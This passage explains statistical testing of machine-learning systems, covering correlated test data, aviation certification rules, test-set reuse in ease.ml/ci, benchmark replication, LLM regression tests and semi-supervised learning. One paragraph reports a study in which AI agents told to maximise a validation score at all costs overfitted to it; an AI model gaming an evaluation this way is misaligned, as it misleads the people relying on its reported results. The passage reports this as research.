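Camera frames from one approach show the same runway in the same light, so a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the next. A test set with 200 labelled frames from each of 500 approaches contains 100,000 images. Because these are not independent tests, the rule of three cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 33,000, even if the system gets every image right.

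Let *ρ* be the correlation between the results for two frames from the same approach. It is 0 if a failure on one frame says nothing about the others, and 1 if all the frames of an approach succeed or fail together. With *N* approaches of *m* frames each, the observed failure rate is as uncertain as it would be with this many independent frames:

effective number = *N* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

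With a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 frames count as only about 995 independent frames (100,000 ÷ 100.5). A test without failures then shows that the failure rate is below roughly one in 330, a bound a hundred times weaker than in the first calculation.

| Test (correlation 0.5) | Frames | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 500 approaches, 200 frames each | 100,000 | 995 |
| 500 approaches, 400 frames each | 200,000 | 998 |
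| 1,000 approaches, 200 frames each | 200,000 | 1,990 |

At this correlation, the images from one approach count for at most two independent frames, however many there are. A faster camera therefore adds almost no evidence, but flying twice as many approaches doubles it.

The testers also have to know the correlation, which they cannot estimate from a test with no failures. Counting each approach as one test is safer, and here gives 3/500, or one failure in about 170 approaches. It also fits the danger better, because a single bad frame hardly matters if the next one is right, but five seconds of wrong corners could lead the aircraft off its path. A sensible requirement would therefore define failure for a whole approach.

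Approaches can be correlated too. If the 500 approaches consist of 50 at each of ten airports, and results at the same airport have a correlation of 0.1, then by the same formula they are equivalent to about 85 independent approaches. The pedestrian test in SMIRK was an extreme case of this problem because it used 200,000 images of three people.

### When each condition must pass separately

Testers need many more approaches if they want a separate result for each condition, like the results for SMIRK's slices. For example, four kinds of weather, day and night, and five types of runway make 40 combinations. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in each combination, testers need 40 × 3,000 = 120,000 approaches without a failure. If they spread only 3,000 approaches evenly over the combinations, each gets 75, and having no failures in those 75 shows only that the failure rate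 for that combination is below 4%.

A good system now has almost no chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 approaches would fail 12 times in 120,000 on average, and the chance that it never fails is about six in a million. The testers therefore have to allow some failures. If they fly 10,500 approaches in each combination and accept up to five failures in each, this system has about a 97% chance of passing all 40. That takes 420,000 approaches in total to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000.

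Finer divisions quickly make such a plan impossible. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants in its guidance for evidence that no safety gaps exist anywhere in the operating conditions. It suggests dividing the conditions into boxes and checking how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. Dividing six quantities, such as visibility and the height of the sun, into five ranges each gives 15,625 boxes. Checking that each box contains data is feasible, but showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 in every box would take 47 million approaches.

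### Whether a statistical test is enough

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, bases its assessment of AI systems on a statistical test. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the method, which the company and the Johannes Kepler University Linz have developed since 2019. It applies to AI in general rather than to aircraft in particular, and has three core requirements:

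1. The developer defines the application domain precisely, in statistical terms.
2. The risk determines the minimum performance, so that a more dangerous use has to meet a stricter requirement.
3. The system passes a statistical test of that requirement on independent samples from the domain.

The auditors also examine the development team's competence, how it gathered the data and how it will monitor the system in use. They have found test data that had leaked into development, badly defined domains and missing checks for changing conditions. A great advantage of the method is that an outsider can repeat the test and dispute the number. The auditors also test the model as a finished product, so they don't have to understand how the network reaches its answers.

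Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated that testers would have to run a program for an impractically long time. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by examining how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

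Neither paper was about neural networks, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The Institution of Engineering and Technology also doubts that testing alone is enough, and it describes a further difficulty specific to AI. Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proof that a system behaves predictably and safely in all its functions. The methods used to build AI differ greatly from those the safety standards recommend, so engineers need other arguments to show that an AI system is safe.

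The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Neither disputes that 3,000 independent approaches can support a claim of one in 1,000, or that 3 billion approaches are too many to fly. TÜV AUSTRIA's method is convincing when the tolerated failure rate is high enough to test. For a catastrophic failure of an aircraft, its second requirement would set a limit too low to verify under the third.

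Even at modest rates, a safety claim depends heavily on how the domain is defined. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports the results of a research project commissioned by EASA. The researchers tried out methods for judging whether data are complete and representative, but none measured either property directly, and all still required careful analysis by experts. Statistical confidence from a test covers only chance variation between samples, so a claim of 95% confidence doesn't include the risk that the samples came from the wrong population.

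Kläs and colleagues put a price on this risk. Let *q* be the share of use that falls outside the tested conditions, for example because a car built for German roads crosses into France. Nobody can test all such situations, so they assume that the system always fails in them:

overall failure rate ≤ (failure rate in the tested conditions) × (1 − *q*) + *q*

In their stop-sign example, *q* is 0.05%, so the model may miss only about 0.15% of the signs in the tested conditions instead of 0.2%. By the same formula, if the limit is one in a billion, the claim fails when more than one approach in a billion takes place outside the tested conditions, even if the model is otherwise perfect. Kläs and colleagues note that estimating *q* usually requires expert judgement as well as statistics, and it's hard to see how an expert could justify an estimate as low as one in a billion.

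### Monitors and second sensors

Aircraft designers rarely let safety depend on one component, so the camera system may not need to meet the lowest limit by itself. A runtime monitor can check each output and warn the crew if it looks doubtful, so a failure is dangerous only if the monitor misses it.

Suppose the camera system fails on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 of those failures. Dangerous failures then occur once in 100,000 approaches. To support the monitor's figure by the rule of three, the testers need 300 failures of the camera system, all of which the monitor catches. At one failure in 1,000 approaches, collecting 300 takes 300,000 approaches, the same number needed to test the two together.

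The testers save effort only if they can obtain failures more easily, for example by searching for them in a simulator. But a monitor that catches simulated failures may miss those that occur in real fog. The saving therefore depends on an argument that the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

A second landing system with a different sensor may help even more, but the benefit depends on how often both systems fail together. If a camera system and a radio-based system each fail once in 100,000 approaches, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same approach once in 10 billion. But if 1% of the camera system's failures coincide with a failure of the radio-based system, both fail once in 10 million approaches, a thousand times as often.

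Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written programs side by side. Testers can't assume that the programs fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low failure rates would again take an impossible number of tests. Independence is easier to argue for different sensors than for different programs, because fog that blinds a camera has little effect on a radio signal. Engineers can support this argument with physics and an analysis of what the systems share, such as a power supply or a database of runway positions. The support then comes from knowledge of the design, and engineers use tests mostly to look for mistakes in it.

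The crew is another safeguard. Pilots who cannot see the runway by a set height must abandon the landing, so a plainly wrong output should not lead to an accident. In poor visibility, an error of only a few metres is harder for them to notice.

### Analysing the network itself

Engineers trust conventional aircraft software partly because they can trace each line of code to a requirement and can sometimes prove properties of a small program mathematically. Critics of testing would like more evidence of this kind, and *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is scarce for neural networks. Traditional proof methods already struggle with programs of several thousand lines, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Existing methods can prove that small changes to an input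 leave the output unchanged, but only for limited networks or for changes to a few parts of the input.

Bensalem and colleagues add that engineers can argue that some conventional programs may have no faults left. This argument is not credible for neural networks, because failures are too easy to find. They therefore aim for statistical guarantees, which again raises the question of how many samples are needed.

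One of the MLEAP project's cases, collision avoidance for drones, avoids much of the problem because the network has to reproduce tables that already list the correct manoeuvre for each combination of inputs. Testers can compare the network with every entry, and they need no confidence interval for those entries. This is not possible for images of runways, which have no such tables. Even with the tables, testers still have to show that the network behaves sensibly between entries and that the tables are right.

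### Weighting failures by expected use

Bensalem and colleagues define a model's error as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. The probabilities describe how often each input occurs in use, which engineers call the operational profile. Suppose a runway finder fails once in 10,000 approaches in good conditions and once in 100 at night in rain. If an airline makes 1% of its approaches at night in rain, the overall failure rate is about one in 5,000. If the share is 10%, the same model fails about once in 900 approaches.

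Weighting lets testers fly many approaches in rare, difficult conditions and correct for this afterwards. It can also hide poor performance in those conditions. A condition that makes up 1% of use adds only 1% of its failure rate to the total, so a system could fail on one such approach in 20 and still meet an overall limit of one in 1,000. Passengers landing in that condition would still face the higher risk, which is a good reason to set a separate limit for each condition as well, despite the added cost of testing.

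*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines the operational profile with evidence of robustness to estimate the chance that a model wrongly classifies a random input in use. To test robustness, a tester makes many small changes to one labelled image, as in the metamorphic test with the tilted X-ray, and measures how often the model gets the variants wrong. Dong and colleagues tried the method on underwater and ground vehicles.

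This gets more use from each label, but the variants resemble each other even more closely than the frames of a video do. They show how the model behaves near situations already recorded. The estimate also depends on an accurate operational profile, and to support a claim of one failure in a billion approaches, the profile would have to be accurate for events that nobody has yet seen.

### What European rules ask of test data

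The EU's AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on sale or into service. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies a number of test cases, a confidence level or a maximum failure rate.

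An EU amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these requirements, which were due to apply to many systems from August 2026. Standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, and safety components covered by the EU's product laws have until 2 August 2028 (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*).

The Act affects aircraft mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07. EASA presents it as a response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 10, 14 (on human oversight) and 15.

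Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation trade article, quotes EASA on what the proposal would require. Organisations would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their training, validation and test data accurately represent those conditions. They would also have to keep the data sets independent of one another and be able to trace where the data came from. A system could not keep learning in service, so the aircraft would use the model that passed the tests until a controlled update replaced it.

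EASA would also initially limit how critical a function an AI system may perform. This provision probably affects the number of tests the most, because it keeps AI out of functions that would need evidence of no more than one failure in a billion. The MLEAP project's damage-inspection system, which assists human inspectors, had a target of 95% accuracy. About 60 independent tests without an error would be enough to show that it met this target.

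In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions a regulator might ask an applicant. They include how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline situations as well as normal ones. EASA wants the amount of evidence to be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system.

The proposal has not yet become law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA is revising its guidance. The new draft (EASA, 2026), released in June and open for comment until 12 August, also covers reinforcement learning and aircraft operations with no person present.

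Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard on how to develop and certify machine learning in aircraft. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing it together, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. A draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that date, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft. The page gives a new target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and an expected date of June 2027 for the supporting material.

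## ease.ml/ci: automatic tests each time a model changes

Outside aviation, many developers change their models every week or every day, and any change can break something that used to work. The Institution of Engineering and Technology points out that conventional safety standards require engineers to assess the impact of each change and verify the system again before it returns to operation. Doing all of this by hand would make frequent updates impractical.

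Ordinary software teams automate much of their testing through continuous integration. Programmers add their changes to a shared copy of the code at least once a day. After each addition, called a commit, a server rebuilds the program, runs a fixed set of tests and reports a pass or a fail.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe what they believed was the first continuous integration system for machine learning. Continuous integration is harder with models because a test on a sample only estimates a model's accuracy, so a model can pass by luck, and because each result that developers see makes the same test set a little less trustworthy.

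### How ease.ml/ci works

Renggli and colleagues distinguish the developers from an integration team, which owns the test data. The work then has four steps:

1. The integration team writes down a condition, a tolerance, a confidence level and the number of models it expects to test.
2. The software calculates how many labelled examples this requires, and the team supplies them.
3. Whenever a developer commits a new model, the software tests it and reports a pass or a fail.
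4. When the agreed number of tests is used up, the software asks for a new test set. Developers can then have the old one.

A condition can refer to the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions on which they differ. For example, the team might require the new model to beat the old one by 2 percentage points, with a tolerance of 1 point. The model passes if the measured gain is above 3 points and fails if it is below 1 point. Any result in between is uncertain, and the team chooses in advance how to treat it. Uncertain models pass in the lenient mode but fail in the strict mode, so the strict mode will nearly always reject a model that is really 2.5 points better.

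Renggli and colleagues recommend the lenient mode for checks of minimum quality, which their users mostly want so they can catch obvious mistakes. A safety requirement needs the strict mode, because the developer should have to show that the model is good enough.

### How many labels one test needs

The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured accuracy is far from the true one. For *n* independent test cases and a tolerance *t*:

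chance of an error of *t* or more ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nt*²)

If the testers permit a chance *d* of such an error, they set the right-hand side equal to *d* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(2/*d*) ÷ (2*t*²)

For a tolerance of 1 point (*t* = 0.01) and a permitted chance of one in 10,000 (*d* = 0.0001), this gives 9.90 ÷ 0.0002, or about 49,500 labels. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, while making the permitted chance ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 labels.

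The formula holds for any true accuracy, so it requires more labels than a very accurate model needs. The zero-failure bound used for aircraft requires far fewer, but it applies only if the model makes no mistakes in the test.

Each of the 32 tests could give a misleading result. If the developers fix all 32 models beforehand, or never see the results, the testers can account for this by dividing the permitted chance of a misleading result by 32. The number of labels needed then rises only modestly, to ln(640,000) ÷ 0.0002, or about 66,800.

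### Why feedback uses up a test set

A test set can overstate a model's accuracy when developers see each result and use it to choose the next model. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 32 models that guess at random. After each one, the developer learns only whether it scored above half. The developer reverses the answers of every model that did not, then combines all 32 by majority vote. The combined model will score about 56% on this test set, although it would score 50% on any other. With 49,500 questions, the same method still gains about 0.8 points, which is most of the 1-point tolerance.

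To guard against this, Renggli and colleagues count every model the developer could have submitted. The first model is fixed. The second can depend on one earlier result, so it has two possibilities, and the third has four. Over 32 tests this adds up to about 4.3 billion possible models. If the test set is accurate for all of them at once, it is accurate for whichever ones the developer submits. Ensuring this means dividing the permitted chance of error by about 2³², which raises the number of labels to about 160,400. Each test with feedback adds roughly 3,470 labels, because each result doubles the number of possibilities.

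| Situation (tolerance 1 point, *d* = 0.0001) | Possible models | Labels, formula above | Labels, Renggli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 49,500 | 46,100 |
| 32 tests, developers see no results | 32 | 66,800 | 63,400 |
| 32 tests, developers see every result | 4.3 billion | 160,400 | 157,000 |
| A new test set for each of 32 tests | 32 | 2.1 million | 2.0 million |

Renggli and colleagues get slightly lower numbers because they use ln(1/*d*), which covers errors in one direction only, instead of ln(2/*d*). This is enough in the strict mode, where the only dangerous error is overrating a model, but it doesn't quite match their description of the tolerance as applying in both directions.

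ease.ml/ci also offers a compromise, in which developers see every result but the test set is retired as soon as a model passes. Until then every result is a fail, so developers learn nothing they could use to adapt the next model to the test set. This leaves only 32 possible models instead of billions, and 63,400 labels are again enough. The compromise works well if passes are rare.

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Labels for safety tests often take much longer. Experts needed 67 seconds per image to check ImageNet, and at that rate 49,500 labels would take more than 900 hours.

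### Comparing two versions with fewer labels

Comparing two models' accuracies is harder than measuring one, because both are uncertain. To know the difference to within 1 point, testers must know each accuracy to within half a point. For 32 comparisons, this takes about 267,000 labels without feedback and 642,000 with it.

However, successive versions of a model usually agree on most inputs. Suppose that an old and a new version give the same answer on 900 of 1,000 inputs. On those 900 they are either both right or both wrong, so testers need labels only for the other 100 to compare the versions' accuracy. If the new version is right on 55 of those 100 and the old version on 30, the new one is 2.5 percentage points more accurate across all 1,000 inputs.

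Agreement also reduces the number of inputs needed, since most of them contribute exactly zero to the difference and the average therefore varies less between samples. If at most a share *p* of the answers differ, Renggli and colleagues can use a sharper inequality, named after Bennett. For *H* comparisons without feedback:

*n* = (ln *H* + ln(4/*d*)) ÷ (*p* × *h*(*t*/*p*)), where *h*(*u*) = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) − *u*

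| 32 comparisons, tolerance 1 point | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed, no limit on disagreement | 267,400 | 641,700 |
| Inputs needed, at most 10% disagreement | 29,000 | 67,700 |
| Labels per new version, disagreements only | 2,900 | 6,800 |

Renggli and colleagues give an even lower figure of 2,188 labels per new version, but their calculation does not allow for repeated use of the same inputs. The last row of the table includes that allowance.

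ease.ml/ci was tested on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 labels for a tolerance of 2 percentage points. Because no two versions gave different predictions on more than 10% of the inputs, the 5,509 labels published by the organisers were enough. The software selected the seventh model over the eighth, which is consistent with their accuracy on the test data.

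Comparing each new version only with the previous one does not reveal mistakes that both share, and if each version is allowed to be 1 point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by 10 points. Testers should therefore also measure absolute accuracy from time to time.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By this theory, the most popular test sets should have become unreliable long ago. Researchers had tuned models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about a decade, using exact scores as feedback. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran existing models on the new sets.

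Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance cannot explain this, since the sampling error on 10,000 new ImageNet images is at most about 1 point.

Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones. If overuse of the old test sets had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point that a model had gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images.

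They supported this with three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all drawn from the same pool of photographs and checked for wrong labels. The versions differed only in how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object named in its label.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who accepted the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
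| At least 70% of workers accepted the label | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A choice that few readers of a test report would think to ask about moved the score by 14 points.

The original images had an acceptance rate of 71%, so the matched version should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that it was harder because the acceptance rates were rough estimates, each based on about ten workers' judgements. The pool contained many unclear images, and some of them got a high rate by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads, which look rigged but are still fair.

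When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the rate was 85% for the original images and 81% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left only 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained. Some of those 3.6 points could still come from overuse. Recht and colleagues concede that their experiment cannot rule out a loss that affects all models equally.

These results are reassuring for deciding which of two models is better, but much less so for checking a safety requirement with a fixed pass mark, such as SMIRK's 93%. A model that exceeds the mark by 5 points on one test set may fall below it on another that experts tried hard to make identical.

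### How much reuse matters in practice

The 160,400 labels protect against a developer who exploits every result as cleverly as possible. Ordinary developers seem to exploit results far less. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings such as the learning rate by their test scores. The scores rose, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and data set in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, nearly half of the runs gained nothing, mostly because the validation data would have led to the same choice of settings. However, each run tried only 30 settings, and even a small gain makes the reported accuracy too high.

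One explanation is that successful methods can be described briefly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models using a validation set, then gave new agents a summary of about 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The new agents largely matched the original results without seeing the validation set. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular test cases.

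The same agents overfitted badly when they could access the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. A company that lets agents improve its models overnight should not rely on evidence about human researchers with milder aims.

Detailed feedback is another risk. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that in the worst case the necessary test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. With feedback on several tasks, the attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when feedback was limited to new records in the overall score. The attack used thousands of submissions, and they leave open how often this problem arises in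 normal development. But safety tests ought to report results for separate groups and conditions, which give developers more information than a single pass or fail. One solution is to give developers detailed results from one test set and keep another for the final decision.

### When the test set no longer resembles use

ease.ml/ci can work out when developers have used a test set too often, because this only requires counting. A new camera at a hospital, or electric scooters on roads where there used to be none, will not set off its alarm. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest turning the procedure round, so that testers run one unchanged model on a series of new test sets.

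Software can compare old and new inputs without labels, and may show that this month's photographs are darker than last year's. But people have to label new cases to find out whether the model still gets them right, or whether the right answers have changed because a screening service now refers milder disease. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 labelled cases are enough to estimate accuracy to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The Institution of Engineering and Technology warns that developers may have to retrain and retest the model and update the safety case if accuracy has fallen.

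People also have to decide when to retire a test set for reasons other than overuse. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because models could recall its published solutions, a problem that counting tests would not have revealed. Developers can still use a retired set to find mistakes, but no longer to support claims about how a model performs on new cases.

### Regression tests for language models

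A regression is a failure on something that used to work. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the new version gained 2.5 points overall but got 30 inputs wrong that the old version had got right. Researchers call these errors negative flips, and they matter to users who relied on the old answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines negative flips in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, where labels or software tests can identify them.

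A new model can be much worse than an older one in one respect. *ReCatcher* (2025), a regression-testing tool for models that write Python code, showed that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing declarations and imports.

Models may also change without notice. In a small manual trial described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider. A single failure could also be due to chance, since language models often give different answers to the same request.

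*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests, based on important tasks and past failures, that would run automatically whenever the model, prompts, search ranking or main documents change. The wording of an answer may vary, but new factual errors or weaker refusals count as regressions. Because developers will know these cases well, a good result shows only that old faults have stayed fixed.

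### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that approves a medical device has to decide how to handle later versions of its model. Requiring a full application for every update would be slow, but letting the manufacturer replace the model freely would make the original approval meaningless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes together with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. According to FDA slides on such plans, the acceptance criteria must be fixed beforehand, much like the conditions in ease.ml/ci.

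Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and false positives as the original. The manufacturer used a locked test set and kept its patients out of the training data. It also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for separate groups of patients. Keeping the original targets prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates. But a manufacturer that reuses the locked test set for later updates faces the same feedback problem as any other developer.

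These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not permit new uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or learning without supervision.

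The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this documentation must be, so a manufacturer cannot yet be sure which retrained models the exemption covers.

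## Semi-supervised learning: training and testing with few labels

Every new test set needs labels, and in many fields people can produce only a few hundred. A hospital with 500 labelled X-rays and 50,000 unread ones can use semi-supervised learning to train a better model than the labels alone would allow. Unlabelled cases can also reduce the number of labels needed for testing, but by far less than in training, and by hardly any for the most reliable models.

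### How pseudo-labelling works

Pseudo-labelling is one of the simplest semi-supervised methods:

1. Developers train a model on the few labelled cases.
2. They run it on the unlabelled cases and keep only the answers to which it gives a high probability, such as 95% or more.
3. They treat these answers, called pseudo-labels, as if people had written them, and train the model again on both kinds of label.
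4. They repeat the last two steps until the model has no more confident answers to add.

Unlabelled inputs help only if they contain information about the right answers. Developers assume that similar inputs usually have the same label, that the inputs form clusters with few cases in between, and that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. If scans of healthy and diseased lungs form two separate clusters, a few labels are enough to identify each cluster, and the unlabelled scans show where the gap between them is. Unlabelled scans help much less if the two kinds of scan overlap.

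A confident mistake can spread through the rounds of training. Suppose the model looks for collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain into the chest. Ten of the 500 labelled scans show a drain, and in all ten the lung is still collapsed, so the model learns to treat a drain as a sign of collapse. The unread scans include 1,000 with a drain, and the model confidently labels them all "collapsed", although in 400 of them the lung has already recovered.

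In the next round, the model trains on ten human labels and 1,000 pseudo-labels that link drains to collapse, and 400 of the pseudo-labels are wrong. It becomes more confident that drains indicate collapse, and may now give the same label to scans with similar-looking tubes, which fell below the threshold in the first round. The procedure does not correct the mistake, because none of the 500 human-labelled scans shows a drain and a healthy lung.

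### When validation labels are scarce too

Researchers usually evaluate semi-supervised methods by hiding most of the training labels in a fully labelled data set. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, argued that this tells developers little about how well the methods will work in practice. They built several methods on the same neural network and ran 1,000 tuning trials for each. They used CIFAR-10 photographs with 4,000 labels and SVHN photographs of house numbers with 1,000 labels.

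| Training method | Error rate, CIFAR-10 | Error rate, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Best semi-supervised method | 13.1% | 5.4% |

The unlabelled images clearly helped, though less than earlier papers had suggested. One had reported that its method cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from about 35% to 12%. For the same method, Oliver and colleagues measured a smaller fall, from 20% to 16%, because they had also tuned the model that used only labelled images. They reached 12.1% without any unlabelled images by training the network on ImageNet and then adjusting it with the 4,000 labels. The same approach did not produce convincing results on house numbers, which look very different from the photographs in ImageNet.

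These error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem Oliver and colleagues found with validation data still matters. Researchers who hid all but 1,000 of the SVHN training labels usually tuned their methods on a validation set of about 7,000 labelled images. A developer with 8,000 labels would train on most of them. Oliver and colleagues therefore tried validation sets a tenth the size of the training set (100 images in this case) and could not tell the methods apart.

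If a model is wrong on 6% of images, its measured error rate on 100 images has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.3-point gap between the best and worst of the five semi-supervised methods. By Hoeffding's inequality, developers would need nearly 20,000 labels to know one error rate to within 1 point. Comparing two methods on the same images removes some of the noise, but Oliver and colleagues found that it did not remove enough to tell the methods apart.

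Oliver and colleagues also tested the effect of unlabelled data containing classes that the model was not meant to recognise. They trained models to recognise the six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 and varied how many of the classes in the unlabelled images were among those six. When the mismatch was large, adding the unlabelled images could produce a worse model than training on the labelled images alone. With pseudo-labelling, this can happen because a model trained to recognise only six animals can label a picture of a lorry only as one of them. The researchers did not retune the methods for this experiment, so careful tuning might reduce the harm. But a developer with few validation labels may not notice the harm.

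A hospital could easily make this mistake by adding every scan in its archive to the training data, including scans of diseases that none of its labels cover.

### Why pseudo-labels cannot replace test labels

Semi-supervised learning reduces the number of labels needed for training, but not for testing. The size of a test set depends on the claim it has to support. By the rule of three, a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 cases requires 3,000 independent labelled cases without a failure, whether the model trained on 500 labels or a million, so a semi-supervised model may well need more labels for testing than for training.

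Pseudo-labels are a poor substitute for missing test labels because they are the model's own answers. If a model is right 90% of the time and testers use its answers as the ground truth, it scores 100%. If they retrain it first, the score shows how much its answers have changed rather than how many are right. In the X-ray example, the 400 recovered lungs would all count as correct detections of a collapse. Using only the most confident pseudo-labels makes the problem worse, because the test then also leaves out the difficult cases.

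Labels from a different model avoid this circularity but can still mislead. Suppose a model that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions labels the test set for two better models, A and B, which are both right wherever the labels are right. Model A is right on 92% of the questions and repeats the labelling errors on the other 8%, so it matches the labels on 98%. Model B is right on 96% and repeats the errors on only 4%, so it matches the labels on 94%. Model B gets the lower score, despite being more accurate, because it repeats fewer of the labelling errors.

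Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the ranking reverses completely under these conditions. They also ran a test on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The order of the ten best models changed a great deal when Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, supplied the answer key.

### Letting a classifier judge software tests

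In *Automatically Classifying Test Results by Semi-Supervised Learning*, Almaghairbe and Roper asked whether a developer testing ordinary software could check a small share of a program's test runs by hand and let a classifier label the rest as pass or fail. The classifier would then be a test oracle learned from examples.

They used versions of three programs with known faults: NanoXML, which reads a common data format, Siena, which sends notifications over a network, and Sed, which edits text using written commands. Between 17% and 39% of the test runs failed. The developer's labels covered 10% to 50% of the runs, including only five to seven failures. The most successful method was self-training, which adds its most confident answers to the training data in each round, as in pseudo-labelling.

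The next table gives the F-measure, which combines sensitivity and precision. A classifier that finds every failure without a false alarm has an F-measure of 1. For the last two columns, the classifier also received the execution trace, a record of which parts of the program ran and in what order.

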